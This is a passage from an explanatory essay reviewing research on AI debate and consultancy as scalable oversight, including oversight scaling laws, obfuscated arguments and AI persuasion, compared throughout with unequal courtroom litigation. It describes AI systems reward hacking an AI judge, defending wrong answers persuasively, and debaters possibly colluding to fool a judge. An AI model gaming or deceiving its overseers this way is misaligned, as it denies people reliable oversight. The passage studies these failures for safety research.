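*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. The questions were about science-fiction stories, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. A software tool marked quotations that really came from the text. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%.

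| Judge | No help | One AI argues | Two AIs debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates between two equal advocates, but less accurate in consultancy, where a single advocate is unopposed. The consultants had improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. When people misjudged a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued poorly, often by choosing the wrong quotations.

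The judges in this experiment mainly lacked information, and verified quotations are a good way to supply it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge who lacks skill. It used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

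Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but on the other tasks it had little or no advantage over the judge's own answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. In court, the share of wrong claims need not be half, because plaintiffs choose which claims to bring. If 90% of debt claims were valid, a judge who believed every debt buyer would be right 90% of the time but would rule against every defendant who didn't owe the money.

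Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose its own answer. Judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so their approval, much like a default judgment, was no evidence that the answer was correct. When a second AI argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted somewhat fewer correct answers but rejected many more of the wrong ones.

### When an opponent helps

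*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps show when adding an opponent is useful. In its experiments, one AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a judge decided whether the solution was correct. The last column of the table shows the gain over hearing only the proposer, on a score that weights recognizing right and wrong solutions equally.

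| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

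The three large gains are statistically significant and the other two results are not. A wide gap in problem-solving ability didn't guarantee a benefit. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings without a gain, judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's objections, and summarized those objections as if they were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. This failure to check resembles the protection-order hearing in which a father offered to show his text messages and the judge wouldn't look at them.

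Where critics helped, they mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, lowering the rate of that error by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. In the terms used for the eviction trials, the main problem was the absence of an opponent rather than weak argument. But the critic was as capable as the proposer, so the result is evidence that brief help from a strong opponent is useful and leaves open how much a weak one could help.

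More rounds of argument may matter when a system can learn how to persuade a particular judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models that train on an AI judge's grades and may learn to earn good grades for bad answers (reward hacking). With a weakened judge, grading stayed most reliable when one system spoke, a second replied and the first answered back. It was less reliable with a single reply and least reliable when the first system spoke alone. With the extra turn, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as a normal judge with one reply. The system in training resembles a repeat player who brings thousands of cases to the same judge, and an opponent makes it slower to find the judge's weak points.

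Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares it with a procedure in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation could also mislead the judge if the consultants settle on the same mistake, or if one gives way to the other as tenants do in courthouse hallways.

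### People as judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can overcome a judge's existing beliefs. The 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in turns of at most 100 words.

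Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

These results are weaker evidence for debate than the title suggests. Each question had two possible answers, so judges who guessed at random after the debate would have risen from 41% to 50% accuracy on average. The percentages imply groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. At those sizes, the 95% interval for the 9-point difference in final accuracy runs from about 6 points in favor of consultancy to 24 in favor of debate. Participants improved after reading a debate, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish that they ended up more accurate than people who heard only one side.

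Results for AI judges without implanted beliefs were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, which could be chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small open model Gemma-3-4B. Sonnet 4 also became less accurate after consultancy, so it may tend to abandon good answers whenever anyone argues with it. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human judges and less so for fully automated oversight.

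### Estimating success as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well oversight works when the overseer is much weaker than the AI it oversees. In their debate game, two AI debaters argue for three rounds. A judge model acts as the overseer and wins by choosing the right answer.

They rated judges and debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which a player's chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings. If $E_J$ is the judge's rating and $E_D$ the debaters', the judge's chance is

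$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_D - E_J)/400}}$$

If the judge and debaters have equal ratings, the judge has a 50% chance. If the debaters' rating is 400 points higher, the judge's chance is about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at this one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. They then modeled the rating in the game, $E(g)$, as a function of general ability, $g$:

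$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

A model with general ability below $g_1$ is too weak to play. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each extra point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of skill. Above $g_2$, more ability no longer helps, as in tic-tac-toe. Unlike the simple contest formula, the method therefore allows for an advantage that levels off.

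Judges with higher general ratings did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods. The debaters' rating hardly changed with their general ability, presumably because a more capable model argues both the true and the false side better. From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimate a 51.7% chance of successful oversight when the debaters' general rating is 400 points above the judge's. That is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

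That estimate requires several assumptions:

- The fitted lines continue beyond the data. The models' general ratings covered only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so a 400-point gap is an extrapolation.
- No plateau appears at higher levels of ability, although the method can represent one.
- The overseer may work in stages. A trusted model first oversees one slightly stronger, which then oversees the next, and every stage must succeed. Four stages with a 90% chance each would succeed together about 66% of the time. The 51.7% applies to whatever number of stages gives the best chance.
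- The two debaters really oppose each other. If they cooperated to fool the judge, the ratings would mean little.

The evidence behind the lines is also thin. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset the better judges hardly did better. The models all predate May 2025 and are far weaker than those of late 2026. The 51.7% is best treated as a demonstration of the method, though it does illustrate that strong debaters need not overwhelm a judge when they are equally matched. That would probably change if only the dishonest side became stronger.

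### When one debater is stronger than the other

Khan and colleagues ran debates between unequal opponents in a tournament of 20 AI debaters. They built the debaters from four models, varying how much they selected for persuasive arguments. Each debater received one Elo rating for arguing for the right answer and another for arguing for the wrong one. Debaters generally had higher ratings when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. But the researchers used the unequal debates only to compute ratings, and measured judges' accuracy in debates between copies of the same model.

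The Elo formula still shows what an unequal debate might look like. If arguing for the truth adds 100 rating points, the honest side would win 64% of debates against an equally skilled opponent, 36% against one 200 points stronger, and 15% against one 400 points stronger. Every 400 points added to the opponent's rating divides the honest side's odds by ten, as a tenfold advantage in effort does in the contest formula at $a = 1$. The Elo formula is thus built on the assumption that the stronger side's advantage never levels off, so it can't show whether it does. Testing this would require reporting accuracy at several sizes of gap between the debaters. None of the experiments described here does so, and research on human lawyers of unequal skill lacks much the same evidence.

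In the original proposal for AI debate, an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to prove its point. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. For a problem of size 100, the honest side might need 100 squared, or 10,000, steps, while the dishonest side could use 2 to the power of 100, a number with 31 digits. This is a mathematical result about formal procedures in an idealized setting, and it doesn't cover advantages in eloquence or in knowledge of the judge.

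### Arguments too long to check

In the prime-counting example, Bob wins because he can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong, but in other cases he can't locate the error. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor, and finding one could be beyond any computer. If he has to name the false claim, he can only guess, and he will almost certainly be wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It makes lying easier than refuting the lie, even when both debaters are equally capable.

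*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one. In the example, he could give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true, which implies that about one is false. Alice must then challenge one of his estimates. If she can't tell which range contains the divisor either, she has no good basis for a challenge, and his doubt about her overall claim stands.

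This lets an honest debater respond to an argument that seems wrong without locating the flaw. A tenant's lawyer might want the same option against a ledger with a thousand entries that can't all be right. But the proof assumes the flaw is hard for both Alice and Bob to find, so it may not protect Bob, the honest debater, from a far more capable opponent who knows where the flaw is.

### Persuasion without a right answer

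Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. Each of the 6,923 participants had a written conversation with either an AI or a human. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare.

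The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. When the debaters returned after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by about 7. Among people surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

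The experiment measured changes in opinion and in giving, neither of which has a correct answer, so it doesn't show that AI would lead a judge to more wrong decisions. Persuasion improves accuracy when the stronger persuader is right. Each participant also heard from only the AI or only the human, as in consultancy, rather than hearing the two argue against each other.

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Limits on length, like those in most debate experiments, may therefore remove much of a more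 capable party's advantage, so these experiments could underestimate that advantage in settings without such limits.

As of late 2026, one-sided use of AI in litigation is poorly documented. Nobody has tested whether AI is adding to debt filings, and dockets generally don't record whether software helped write a complaint. A debt buyer with thousands of similar cases could spread the cost of an AI drafting tool over all of them. A defendant can ask a chatbot for help writing an answer to the complaint, but that doesn't help the large majority who never respond.

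### How these experiments differ from courts

The differences affect how far results from AI debate apply to lawsuits, and the reverse:

- **Known answers.** Researchers choose questions with an answer key, so they can measure accuracy directly. Most studies of courts can only count who won. Questions with clear answers may also be easier to judge than disputes over what is reasonable or how much a broken heater should reduce the rent.
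- **Guaranteed participation.** Both debaters always speak. In California's debt cases, 8% of defendants respond. If human judges were right 88% of the time in contested cases and 78% in the rest, as in the story experiment, a system with 8% contested would be right about 79% of the time and would lose nearly all the benefit of debate.
- **Equal speaking time and evidence.** The debaters usually have the same word limit, the same documents and often the same underlying model. A landlord's lawyer may have the payment records, a drafted settlement and a whole morning in the hallway, against a tenant who has a few minutes before the judge.
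- **No money or enforcement at stake.** A debater can't offer its opponent $2,000 to drop the argument, threaten it with months of legal costs or agree to a payment plan. The experiment ends when the judge answers. In court, a correct ruling may still accomplish nothing, as the tenant in the South Bronx learned when her landlord ignored a year of repair orders.
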